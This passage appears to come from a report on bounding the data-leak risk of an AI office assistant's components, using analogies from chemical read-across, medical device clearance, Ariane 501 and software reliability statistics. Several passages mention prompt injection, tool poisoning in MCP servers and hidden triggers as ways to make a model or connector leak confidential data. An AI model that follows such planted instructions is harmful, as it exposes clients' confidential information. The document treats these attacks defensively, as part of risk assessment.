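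Predictions of damage to genes did better, reportedly agreeing with tests for 94% of chemicals. At first they had agreed for only 85%, with disagreements on 21 of the 144 chemicals. The agency argued that the test was probably wrong in 12 of these cases, because laboratories had used a method known to be insensitive to that class of chemical. Counting those 12 as correct predictions gives 94%. This may well be fair, but the agency decided to trust the predictions after seeing the results.

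The agency traced the other nine disagreements to their causes. Three came from unsuitable analogues and four from having no relevant data on any analogue. In the remaining two, the experts had no analogues with positive results and the tests showed only a weak effect. In six of the nine, the experts had predicted "low" for a chemical that damaged genes, because there were no data on similar chemicals and no suspicious feature in its structure. The EFSA rule is meant to prevent this kind of failure, in which an assessor treats the lack of a known danger sign as evidence of safety.

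The experts also predicted toxicity to fish well. Their predictions agreed with the tests for 82% of the chemicals, overestimated toxicity for 11% and underestimated it for 7%. It helps that many organic chemicals are known to kill fish by disrupting cell membranes, and that the strength of this effect depends largely on how readily the substance dissolves in fat. An assessor can calculate that property from the chemical's structure, although the calculation worked poorly for some classes in the project, such as compounds containing metals.

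EPA explains that some predictions disagreed with test results because the predictions were for pure substances, while European companies had tested their products roughly as sold, with impurities. Similarly, a developer's results for a summarising model on its own may differ from the firm's, because the firm runs the model with its own instructions and document converter and the settings the supplier chose.

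In one respect the predictions covered more than the tests did. For 66 of 143 chemicals, the experts raised concerns about harms that the basic European tests could not have detected, such as cancer and harm to a developing fetus. A stand-in can be valuable in the same way if someone has studied it for longer, or for more types of harm, than the firm could study the untested component.

The agency concluded that its approach was useful for screening new chemicals and finding those that need further scrutiny. But it didn't recommend predictions as a one-for-one replacement for the tests for poisoning, irritation or allergies.

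### Automated read-across

With computers, researchers can check read-across on far larger sets of chemicals. They usually do this with a *hold-out* test, in which they hide the known result for a chemical, predict it from the results for other chemicals and compare the two. EPA scientists developed a program called GenRA (generalised read-across), which predicts a chemical's toxicity from the results of its nearest neighbours, weighted by similarity. Shah, Liu and colleagues (2016) used it to predict animal test results for 600 chemicals. They described the chemicals in two ways, by their structures and by their activity in 821 laboratory assays, most of which expose cells or proteins to the substance.

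The laboratory activity was often a better guide to toxicity than chemical structure or the two combined. For the firm, this suggests comparing how two models behave under the same attacks before checking whether they share a maker or architecture. A shared architecture is roughly equivalent to a shared chemical structure. It is a sensible place to start the search for a stand-in, but weak evidence on its own.

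Luechtefeld, Marsh and colleagues (2018) made the most ambitious claim, in *Machine Learning of Toxicological Big Data Enables Read-Across Structure Activity Relationships (RASAR) Outperforming Animal Test Reproducibility*. They used ECHA's records to find chemicals that companies had put through the same animal test more than once. A repeat test gave the same result 78% to 96% of the time, depending on the type of harm. But when the first test had found a hazard, a repeat test found it again only 50% to 87% of the time. Their more advanced model, which used all the available data on similar chemicals, reached a balanced accuracy of 80% to 95% in hold-out tests across nine types of harm. A simpler version, closer to ordinary read-across, reached 70% to 80%, and only with limits on which chemicals it had to predict.

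*Balanced accuracy* is the average of two rates, the share of hazardous chemicals a method catches and the share of harmless ones it clears. It corrects for the large number of harmless chemicals that inflated the 1993 results. For skin allergies, the EPA's experts caught 9 of 28 sensitisers (32%) and cleared 108 of 112 other chemicals (96%), so their balanced accuracy was 64%, although their overall agreement was 84%. But a balanced accuracy of 80% could mean that a method catches 95% of hazards or only 65%, so a regulator who wants to bound the risk needs the share of hazards caught as a separate figure.

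Alves, Borba and colleagues (2019) sharply criticized the work, arguing that the researchers had not properly cleaned their chemical data or followed accepted practice for validating such models. Luechtefeld and his co-authors replied that their critics were judging a new method, which learns from very large, imperfect data sets, by the standards of traditional models built from small, carefully checked ones.

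The reply is partly convincing, since errors in individual records matter less when a model learns from hundreds of thousands of them. But the hold-out scores could still be too high. If the same substance appears twice under different names, one copy can end up in the training data and the other in the test, and the model can then score well by repeating an answer it was trained on. The comparison with animal tests also shows only that the model predicts recorded results about as well as a second animal test would. Both could miss harms that occur in people but not in the animal.

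### Medical devices cleared by comparison

In the United States, most medical devices that need review reach the market by comparison with an earlier device. Under this route, called 510(k) after a section of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally marketed. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must provide data showing that the device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Most applicants don't have to run a clinical trial. The highest-risk devices normally go through premarket approval instead, which requires direct evidence of safety and effectiveness.

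*Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen, 2011) examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 of devices that the FDA considered a risk for major harm or death. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), 21 (19%) through premarket approval, and 8 (7%) were exempt from review.

Serious failures do occur among devices cleared by comparison, but we can't conclude from these figures that such devices fail more often, because the study counted recalls without counting the devices that could have been recalled. The FDA clears about 3,000 devices a year through 510(k) and gives full approval to only a few dozen new ones. If cleared devices outnumbered approved ones on the market by 98 to 2, the 80 recalls of cleared devices would come from a group 49 times as large as the one behind the 21 recalls of approved devices, and an approved device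 would be about 13 times as likely to be recalled. That wouldn't prove that clearance by comparison is safer, since approved devices include heart valves and implanted defibrillators, which are dangerous whenever they fail.

A recall is also a crude measure of harm. It counts once whether a company has sold fifty devices or fifty thousand, and it may result from a contaminated batch that no design review could have caught. Problems that nobody reports don't lead to recalls. An operator comparing leak reports for two kinds of plugin faces the same difficulties, and needs to know how many tasks each kind handled and how closely each was monitored.

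Two studies published together in *JAMA* in 2023 did more to answer the question. In one, Everhart, Sen and colleagues followed 35,176 devices that the FDA cleared between 2003 and 2018, whether or not they were later recalled. By the end of 2020, 4,007 of them (11.4%) had a recall in one of the FDA's two more serious classes. A device was more likely to have a recall if its predicates had unresolved recalls when the FDA cleared it.

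Kadakia, Dhruva and colleagues looked only at Class I recalls, the most serious kind. They found 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had such a recall between 2017 and 2021, and could identify the predicates of 127. Of those 127 devices, 56 (44%) had a predicate that had also had a Class I recall. Devices with a Class I recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have a predicate with one. Manufacturers had used 104 of the 156 devices as predicates for 265 later devices.

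Neither study proves that the comparison caused the later failures. An infusion pump can kill a patient in more ways than a bandage can, so a pump and its successor are both more likely to need a recall. Matching may not remove every such difference. But the results are what we would expect if faults pass from a predicate to its descendants.

### How a chain of comparisons drifts

A device can serve as a predicate soon after the FDA clears it, so comparisons form long chains. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced one such chain for DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with a metal ball that turned in a metal cup. The FDA cleared it without a clinical trial. Its ancestry included 95 devices over more than five decades and led back to metal-on-metal designs that surgeons had largely abandoned. Those designs dated from before 1976, when Congress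 first required this kind of review.

DePuy recalled the ASR hips in August 2010. Data from the joint registry for England and Wales suggested that about 13% of patients with an ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. Wear between the metal surfaces can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. Each device in the chain may have resembled its predicates, but none of the comparisons had shown how often the finished hip would fail in patients.

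The chain also began with devices that nobody had reviewed systematically, because those already on sale when the 1976 law took effect could serve as predicates. A new device can be equivalent to such a predicate and just as unsafe or ineffective. In *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011), the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that 510(k) clearance was therefore not a finding that a device is safe and effective.

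A chain of comparisons raises the firm's bound at each step. The bound on the main model's leak rate is 2 in 10,000, and the margin of 1.5 raises it to 3 in 10,000 for the summarising sub-model. If the firm replaces that sub-model, compares the new one with the old one instead of the main model, and needs the same margin again, the bound would be 4.5 in 10,000. A third sub-model, compared with the second using the same margin, would have a bound of 6.75 in 10,000, more than two thirds of the risk limit.

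If the firm leaves out the extra margins, its stated bound stays at 3 in 10,000, even though each new sub-model could be up to 1.5 times as leaky as the last. Each added comparison also lowers the confidence the firm can claim. The third figure depends on one upper limit for the main model and three for the comparisons, so if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, the firm can claim only about 80% confidence in the result. Comparing every sub-model directly with the main model avoids the build-up of margins. Testing one of the sub-models directly would let the firm start a new chain from a measured result.

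### Reused software and the loss of Ariane 501

A component can also be its own stand-in, when engineers move it unchanged to a new system and rely on its record in the old one. Engineers did this with Ariane 4 software on the first Ariane 5 rocket. On 4 June 1996, the rocket veered off course, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of its flight sequence. An inquiry board set up by the French and European space agencies published its findings that July in *Ariane 5: Flight 501 Failure*.

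The software ran in the unit that measured the rocket's position and movement. One function aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers had left it running for the first part of the flight so that they could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but its engineers kept the function because they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

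The function converted a value related to horizontal speed from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed about five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value exceeded that limit, the conversion failed and the unit shut down. The backup unit ran the same software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the unit's error message as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

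The original engineers had identified seven variables that could overflow and protected four. They left the other three unprotected to save processing capacity, because physical limits or a large safety margin seemed to make an overflow impossible. That reasoning was sound for Ariane 4's trajectory. But the specification for the Ariane 5 unit didn't include the new rocket's trajectory, and nobody tested the unit on that trajectory before launch. The inquiry board found that such a test could have revealed the fault.

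More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have helped predict how the software would perform on Ariane 5. Its failure rate may have been practically zero on Ariane 4's trajectory, but the same software would have failed every time on Ariane 5's.

A summarising sub-model could fail just as abruptly. Suppose it can process 50 pages, and the program around it cuts off everything after that. If the firm's contracts list their confidential terms in a final appendix, the sub-model handles those terms correctly in contracts of up to 50 pages. In longer contracts, the program cuts off all or part of the list, and the sub-model may include a confidential price in a summary for a client. Thousands of successful tests on short contracts would not reveal this problem. The firm should therefore record the range of each condition covered by the stand-in's tests, such as document length, language and file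 type, and have the system reject or hold any task outside those ranges.

### Choosing a stand-in for the sub-model

The firm's main model, its chosen stand-in, is not an obvious neighbour of the sub-model, because the two may come from different developers and differ greatly in size. A previous version of the sub-model, or another model trained from the same base, would probably be closer, but the firm could use it only if someone had tested it for leaks. Two or three tested neighbours would be better than one, because a large spread in their leak rates would show that similar models can behave differently. Chemists who find no close neighbour can search a larger database or fall back on a general default, such as the threshold of toxicological concern, so they gain little by accepting a more distant one.

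The firm also needs some idea of why models leak. It could give both models the same contract several times, changing one thing each time, such as whether a price is marked confidential or whether a planted instruction appears in the text or in a footnote. If both models leak under the same conditions, a common cause is more likely and the comparison is stronger. If the main model leaks when the instruction is in a footnote and the sub-model leaks when prices are unmarked, any similarity in their totals is a coincidence and may disappear when the firm's documents change.

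Finally, a developer can check the method with a hold-out test. For example, a developer that has directly measured the leak rates of 20 summarising models can treat each in turn as untested, calculate a bound for it from its neighbours, and check whether the measured rate is higher than the bound. This counts the cases where the bound was too low, which an average error would hide.

If none of the 20 exceeds its bound, the miss rate could still be as high as 15% by the rule of three, and showing a rate below 5% would take about 60 models. These figures assume that the next model resembles those tested and that the 20 results are independent, which they won't be if many of the models share a base. The firm has only one main model and one sub-model, so it can't run such a test by itself and would have to rely on developers or on a group of operators willing to pool their leak results.

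## Setting a failure rate from trials and from comparable components

Staff can't use the office assistant's email connector to write to clients while the firm's mail server blocks all outside addresses. Before lifting part of the block, the firm needs to know how often the connector sends something to the wrong person, and it still has no figure for this. It can test the connector directly, which is easier than testing the summarising sub-model because a program can check the result of every call. If testing costs too much, the firm can look for a default rate among similar connectors.

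### An exact limit from trials

In each trial, the firm gives the connector a message, any attachments and the name of a recipient. A recorder on the mail server logs what leaves and where it goes. The firm counts a leak if the message or an attachment reaches anyone other than that recipient.

By the rule of three, 3,000 calls without a leak give a 95% upper confidence bound of 1 in 1,000 on the leak rate. That bound takes up the whole risk limit and leaves nothing for the main model or the other components. After 30,000 calls without a leak, the bound is 1 in 10,000, or 10% of the risk limit. At two seconds a call, the longer trial takes about 17 hours.

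An advisory annex to IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, contains the same figures. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the annex's table for software that already has a record of use. The second of the standard's four safety levels requires 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%. The third level requires 30,000 and 46,000.

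If the connector does leak during the trial, the firm needs the *exact binomial limit*. Suppose that it finds *k* leaks in *n* calls. The limit is the leak rate *p* at which a result this good, meaning *k* leaks or fewer, would have a chance of only 5%. With no leaks, the equation is the one behind the rule of three. With one leak it becomes

(1 − *p*)^*n* + *np*(1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1) = 0.05,

where the first term is the chance of no leaks and the second the chance of exactly one. Each further leak adds a term.

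| Leaks found | Upper limit after 30,000 calls | Calls needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 1.6 in 10,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 2.1 in 10,000 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 2.6 in 10,000 | 77,500 |
| 5 | 3.5 in 10,000 | 105,100 |

The firm should choose the number of calls before it starts. If it finds one leak in 30,000 calls and then extends the trial to 47,400, hoping to find no more, it gives the connector a second chance to pass. A connector with a true leak rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

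A trial can include failures if nobody changes the software, since the binomial limit allows for them. Daniels and Tudor are therefore too strict when they write that the mathematics requires a trial without failures and that testers have to start again after any failure. But they are right when the software is repaired, because a program that ran for 10,000 hours with ten failures, each followed by a repair, has a weaker record than one that ran for 10,000 hours without failing. They also cite evidence that defects cluster, including a study of a numerical library in which about 80% of the components had no defects. If the connector confuses two people with the same surname, the firm should therefore look for other faults in how the connector finds addresses.

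### What the trials have to get right

The calculation assumes that every call has the same chance of a leak, regardless of earlier calls. Daniels and Tudor give a counterexample, a program with a counter that returns to zero after 65,535. The program runs correctly 65,535 times and gives a wrong output on the next run. The connector might have a similar fault if it keeps a list of recent addresses that fills up after a few weeks. Testers who restart it before each call would never see the fault, so the trial should include long unbroken runs.

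Calls that share an address book may also fail together, like tasks made from the same template. If the firm makes its 30,000 calls in 3,000 sessions of ten, with a different address book for each session, it may have only 3,000 independent results, and the upper limit would again be 1 in 1,000.

The trials must also resemble real use. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) requires each test case to have the same probability of selection as in operation. Suppose 5% of the messages staff send go to someone who shares a surname with another contact, but only 1% of the trial messages do. The firm has then tested only 300 such calls, which gives an upper limit of 1% on their leak rate. Since they make up 5% of real messages, they alone could cause leaks in 5 of every 10,000 calls, five times the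 stated bound.

For the same reason, the firm can't simply reuse the supplier's statistics from other customers. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, noted that an operating system's reliability differs greatly between sites. They wrote that nobody knew how to measure the stress an environment puts on software, so nobody could convert a result from one environment to another.

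Bishop and colleagues also list perfect checking of each result as an assumption. If the recorder detects only 80% of leaks, 30,000 apparently clean calls support a limit of 1.25 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The recorder could miss a leak if, for example, the connector sends hidden copies without using the mail server.

Finally, a new version of the connector makes the trial result out of date. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, calls the instability of such software "structural". The firm therefore has to turn off the connector's automatic updates and repeat the overnight trial before installing a new version.

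### Rates too low to show by testing

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't establish the very low failure rates that some systems need. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers an aircraft system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure.

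Such requirements aren't absurd. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that even at one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of a failure over 30 years. Similarly, a popular connector that handles a billion calls a year could leak 100,000 times a year at a rate of 1 leak in 10,000 calls.

Repairing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement can still take far too long. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from data on a program whose failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the aircraft requirement, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

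Littlewood and Strigini show the same slowdown in a command and control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so developers remove them early and later repairs improve reliability less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and developers need another long run to be confident that it hasn't.

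The email connector is much easier to test than an aircraft, because the firm needs only a modest failure rate and can make test calls much faster than staff make real ones. Butler and Finelli acknowledge this exception. In their example, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but one that receives one input a month needs 16 days if each test takes a tenth of a second.

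The exception doesn't cover rare disasters. If the firm wanted to show that the connector mails out the whole contract archive in no more than 1 in 10 million calls, it would need 30 million calls without that failure. At two seconds each, the calls would take almost two years, and the supplier would probably have replaced the connector by then. A limit on the size of outgoing messages would be a better safeguard.

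### How much the remaining doubt matters

An upper confidence limit leaves some doubt, and it isn't obvious how to handle that doubt. The builders of the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain faced this problem in the early 1990s, when they wanted to show that its software-based protection system would fail in no more than 1 in 10,000 demands. Nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review then found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could provide more of the protection. Regulators accepted this figure, and later tests under representative conditions supported it.

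According to Bishop and colleagues, some of the reasoning at Sizewell was roughly that experts who were reasonably confident the failure rate was below 1 in 10,000 could claim a more cautious 1 in 1,000 and then treat that figure as certain. Bishop and colleagues examined whether such reasoning is ever justified.

Suppose that an expert has read the email connector's documentation and has confidence 1 − *x* that its leak rate is at most *y*. The expert can't say anything more precise. The chance of a leak on the next call is the average of all the possible leak rates, weighted by how likely the expert thinks each one is. This average is highest if the leak rate is exactly *y* when the expert is right, and if the connector leaks on every call when the expert is wrong. The chance of a leak is therefore at most

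(1 − *x*) × *y* + *x* × 1 = *x* + *y* − *xy*.

If the expert is 95% confident that the rate is no more than 2 in 10,000, then *x* = 0.05 and *y* = 0.0002, and the result is 0.05 + 0.0002 − 0.00001 = 0.05019, or about 5%. That is 50 times the office assistant's risk limit. Almost all of it comes from the expert's 5% doubt, so a stronger claim about the leak rate would hardly lower it. The result would still be 5% if the expert were 95% confident that the connector never leaks.

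Bishop and colleagues quote as typical an argument in which an expert is 99% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 and so treats 1 in 1,000 as certain. The argument fails because, by the same formula, the chance of failure in the worst case is about 1%, ten times the figure claimed. To justify 1 in 1,000, the expert would need slightly more than 99.9% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000.

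### Reducing the doubt

Bishop and colleagues call this conservatism "very unforgiving" until the expert can add extensive evidence of operation without failure. Trials without failure help because even one rules out a connector that leaks on every call.

To see how much they help, suppose that if the expert is wrong, the leak rate is some higher value *q*. Such a connector would get through *n* calls without a leak with probability (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is large, clean calls soon make it implausible. If *q* is small, it stays plausible but adds little to the risk. The worst case lies between these extremes, and a short calculation finds it for each number of calls:

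| Clean calls | Highest chance of a leak on the next call |
|---|---|
| 0 | 502 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 20 in 10,000 |
| 100 | 3.9 in 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 2.1 in 10,000 |

The first hundred calls therefore remove most of the effect of the doubt. As long as *x* is small, the amount left above *y* is roughly 0.37*x*/*n*. But no number of clean calls can bring the result below 2 in 10,000, because the expert's statement allows the leak rate to be exactly that. The result can go lower only if the expert has a reason to believe in a smaller *y*. The 95% upper confidence limit has no such floor because it doesn't use anyone's beliefs. For the same reason, it doesn't give the chance of a leak on the next call.

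Other evidence can lower the failure rate to assume if the expert is wrong. Suppose the mail server allows only 1% of the connector's calls to reach anyone outside the firm, and the firm counts only outside leaks. A connector that misbehaves on every call then has a leak rate of 1% instead of 100%. Even with no trials, the chance of a leak is at most 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6.9 in 10,000.

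The expert's initial confidence has to rest on evidence other than the trials, or the firm would count the trials twice. That evidence might be a review of the code or the connector's record elsewhere. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) examines how to combine statistical evidence with claims such as "proven in use" and "globally at least equivalent", which often come up when regulators license critical systems.

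Experts can also be overconfident. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as cases where assessments went badly wrong despite thorough and costly checks. An expert who claims 99.99% confidence after reading a connector's documentation probably hasn't allowed for the possibility that their own assessment is wrong. The firm should prefer a modest initial confidence followed by a few thousand trials.

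### Forming a default rate from a class

If the firm can't test a connector itself, it can assign a default leak rate based on similar connectors. To set that rate properly, someone would first define the class, for example mail connectors that only look up addresses and send messages. They would then choose members of the class at random, measure each one's leak rate under comparable conditions, and take a value near the top of the range.

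An average would be too low for this purpose. Suppose 93 of 100 connectors never leak and the other seven leak in 1% of tasks. The average leak rate is 7 in 10,000, which is within the office assistant's risk limit. But a firm that installs one of the seven has a leak rate of 1 in 100, ten times the limit. The average can help predict total leaks across many firms, but it doesn't bound the risk for any one of them.

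The highest rate in a large enough sample makes a better default. If someone tests 59 connectors chosen at random, the chance that all of them come from the least leaky 95% of the class is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the worst of the 59 is at least as leaky as 95% of the class. Each connector also needs enough calls, because after 3,000 clean calls even a perfect connector has an upper limit of 1 in 1,000, and the default could not be lower than that. Making 30,000 calls to each connector would lower the limit but take 1.77 million calls in total, compared with 30,000 to test only the firm's own connector, so setting a default this way is worthwhile only if many operators share it.

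Nobody appears to have published leak rates of this kind for MCP servers. Researchers have published surveys of flaws, but the results depend heavily on what they looked for. In 2025, Hasan and colleagues scanned the code of 1,899 open-source servers. *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) reports that 7.2% of these servers had general vulnerabilities and 5.5% showed signs of *tool poisoning*, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions for the model. Kumar and colleagues used different scanners and a broader definition of weakness, and arrived at 86%, about twelve times the 7.2% figure.

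*Exposed by Design* reports a July 2026 test of 414 live servers that found 68 vulnerabilities worth reporting, such as ways to make a server run an attacker's database commands. One server can have several vulnerabilities, so at most about 16% of the servers were affected. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, checked 7,973 live servers and found that 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in. They also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in how each handled logins.

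The choice of comparable components matters as much as the test. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) covers 8,401 projects from six marketplaces and classifies more than half of them as low-value or abandoned. A default failure rate from such a collection is a poor guide to the risk of a mail connector from a large software company, which could be safer because the company has a security team or riskier because the connector attracts more attackers. An operator that would never install an abandoned project should at least leave such projects out of the sample.

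### When scanners disagree

The evidence on skills, an assistant's stored instructions, is even harder to turn into a single rate. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compared three automatic scanners on 67,453 skills from a public registry. One collects verdicts from antivirus programs, one searches for suspicious patterns in code and text, and one looks for risky instructions and permissions. Only 0.69% of the skills raised an alarm on all three. Of the skills that raised any alarm, 81.9% did so on just one.

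Koc and colleagues argue that the scanners disagree because they examine different things. The registry's automatic review labelled 206 skills malicious. The antivirus scanner had flagged 72.8% of these, while the scanner for risky instructions had flagged only 6.8%. The scanner for risky instructions had flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that the review labelled suspicious.

An operator could therefore put the share of bad skills at 0.3% by counting only those labeled malicious, or at about 38% by including those labeled suspicious. Koi Research had earlier audited 2,857 skills from the same registry and found 341 malicious ones, or 12%. Koc and colleagues don't claim to measure how common malicious skills are, and an AI model produced the registry's labels, so the 0.3% and 38% figures may both be wrong. Several of these researchers work for NVIDIA, which makes the scanner for risky instructions.

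For a cautious bound, the operator can treat a skill as suspect if any scanner flags it. This will include many harmless skills, because a flag may mean only that a skill could do a lot of damage if it misbehaved. It will also miss some harmful skills, because none of the scanners fully records what an assistant does when it runs a skill.

### Why a share of flawed components is not a leak rate

Even with an accurate figure for the share of flawed servers, the firm wouldn't know how often a task leads to a leak. A leak occurs only if the firm has installed a flawed server, the task uses the flawed function, the input triggers the flaw, and the result exposes something confidential. A survey gives a figure only for the first condition.

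Suppose that 7.2% of servers are flawed, that a tenth of tasks use the flawed function, that 1 in 1,000 of those tasks contains a hostile input, and that half of the hostile inputs succeed. The average leak rate is then

0.072 × 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0000036,

or about 4 in a million tasks. But if the firm has installed one of the flawed servers and an attacker can put a hostile input into every task, the leak rate is 0.1 × 0.5, or 5%. The survey figure of 7.2% is compatible with both results, although one is nearly 14,000 times the other.

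Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers that required no login. Most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data, but one belonged to a company's customer records system and let anyone who could connect read more than 5,000 records, including names, addresses and phone numbers. Both kinds of server count equally in the 40.55%.

A server without known flaws can also leak data. If the email connector picks the wrong one of two people with the same name, a security scanner will probably report nothing, because the code contains no weakness that an attacker could exploit.

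A survey can still help the firm choose a cautious value for *x*, the chance that the connector is worse than an expert believes. If the firm has good reason to think that a connector without security flaws leaks in at most 2 of 10,000 calls, it can use the survey's share of flawed servers as *x*. With no trials, the chance of a leak is about 7% using the 7.2% from Hasan and colleagues, and about 86% using the 86% from Kumar and colleagues. After 3,000 clean calls, the results are 2.1 and 5.0 in 10,000. The choice of survey matters much less after the trials than before them, so a short test of the connector is more useful than a long search for the right survey.

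### The objection that software does not fail at random

Many safety engineers object to giving software a failure rate. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, points out that hardware parts break at random, at rates engineers can measure, whereas software fails because of its design. In her view, counting software failures as if they were random does little to reveal the design problems that cause them, and AI models make this harder.

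Daniels and Tudor describe a program that mishandles 29 February. If it starts on 1 March 2016, it runs for 35,040 hours without a failure and then fails on 29 February 2020. Industries disagree about how to set failure rates for software. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, but DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, warns against basing a failure rate on how carefully the developers worked.

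A predictable program can still have a failure rate because its inputs are unpredictable. Butler and Finelli, who are not optimistic about testing, accept that software is either correct or incorrect, but they still model its failures as random because its inputs come from the outside world. Bishop and colleagues add that "systematic" means only that a program will fail again if exactly the same circumstances recur. Nobody knows in advance which circumstances those are or when they will arise.

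Suppose the email connector always chooses the wrong address when two contacts share a surname and a first initial. If staff write to such a contact in 1 of every 20,000 messages, the leak rate is 1 in 20,000. Testers can bound this rate with trials drawn from ordinary messages, even if they never discover the fault. The reply therefore succeeds for accidental leaks under stable conditions.

It doesn't correct for conditions that the trial leaves out but the connector will meet later, as with the leap year. Khlaaf recommends defining an *operational design domain*, a term from automated driving for the conditions in which a system is meant to work. The firm could list the supported address books, file types, languages and message sizes, and deliberately test the limits of each. It can also set the clock forward to the end of February. These tests look for particular faults, so the firm shouldn't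 count them among the 30,000 calls drawn from ordinary use.

The reply fails against attackers, who choose their inputs. Someone who knows about the connector's fault can exploit it in every message, and the leak rate then depends on how often that person attacks. In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 vulnerabilities from 45 MCP servers. In 81% of them, untrusted input could reach a sensitive operation, and attackers typically exploit such flaws with a malicious prompt. A dishonest supplier could also make the connector behave well until a chosen date. Daniels and Tudor note that software with a hidden trigger may work normally for years, so 30,000 clean calls would be no evidence that the connector lacks one.

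The firm therefore needs separate arguments for accidents and attacks. Its trials give an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 calls for accidental leaks by the tested version of the connector. If the assistant can make only one call per task, the same limit applies per task. For attacks, the firm assumes that the connector will do whatever an attacker wants and relies on the mail server. It sets the server to accept only colleagues and approved clients as recipients and to send each client's files only to that client.

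A hostile connector could still paste one client's prices into a message to another. Unless the firm can block this as well, it has to assume the supplier is honest and nobody has taken over the connector, and it should record both assumptions next to the figure of 1 in 10,000.

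## How default limits for untested chemicals were set and checked

To set a default leak rate for mail connectors, someone would have to test a sample of them and publish the results. Toxicologists have done similar work for chemicals. Their *threshold of toxicological concern* is a daily intake below which they presume that an untested chemical poses little risk, based on tests of other chemicals in its class.

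EFSA, the EU's food safety agency, applies the threshold to substances including impurities in food additives and some breakdown products of pesticides. *Guidance on the use of the Threshold of Toxicological Concern approach* (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2019) describes it as a tool for screening and setting priorities, and doesn't allow it where EU food law requires toxicity data or where enough data exist to assess the chemical itself.

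### From animal tests to three limits

In *Correlation of Structural Class with No-Observed-Effect Levels*, Munro, Ford and colleagues (1996) gathered 2,941 results for 613 organic chemicals, including pesticides, drugs and food additives. Each result was a *no-effect level*, the highest dose in an animal study with no observed effect. For each chemical, they kept only the lowest result, from the most sensitive species, sex and type of harm. If it came from a study lasting only a few months, they divided it by three to allow for longer exposure.

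They normally left out studies in which no dose had caused an effect, because a study too weak to detect harm would look reassuring. They also kept some low results that they doubted. For example, they included a study that had reported birth defects from a tiny dose of isopropyl alcohol, although other evidence didn't support the finding.

They sorted the chemicals into three classes using 33 questions, mostly about chemical structure, that Cramer, Ford and Hall had published in 1978. Class I contains simple structures that the body breaks down efficiently. Class III contains structures that give no strong reason to presume safety, and class II lies between. The classes differed in toxicity, with median no-effect levels of 116, 26 and 9 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day for classes I, II and III.

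For each class, Munro and colleagues then found the 5th percentile of the no-effect levels, the dose that 95% of them exceed. They multiplied it by 60, for a 60-kilogram person, and divided by 100, the usual safety margin for applying animal results to people. For class III, the 5th percentile was 0.15 milligrams per kilogram a day, so the limit is 0.15 × 60/100 = 0.09 milligrams, or 90 micrograms, a day.

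| Class | Chemicals tested | 5th percentile (milligrams per kilogram a day) | Limit (micrograms per person a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 137 | 3.0 | 1,800 |
| II | 28 | 0.91 | 540 |
| III | 448 | 0.15 | 90 |

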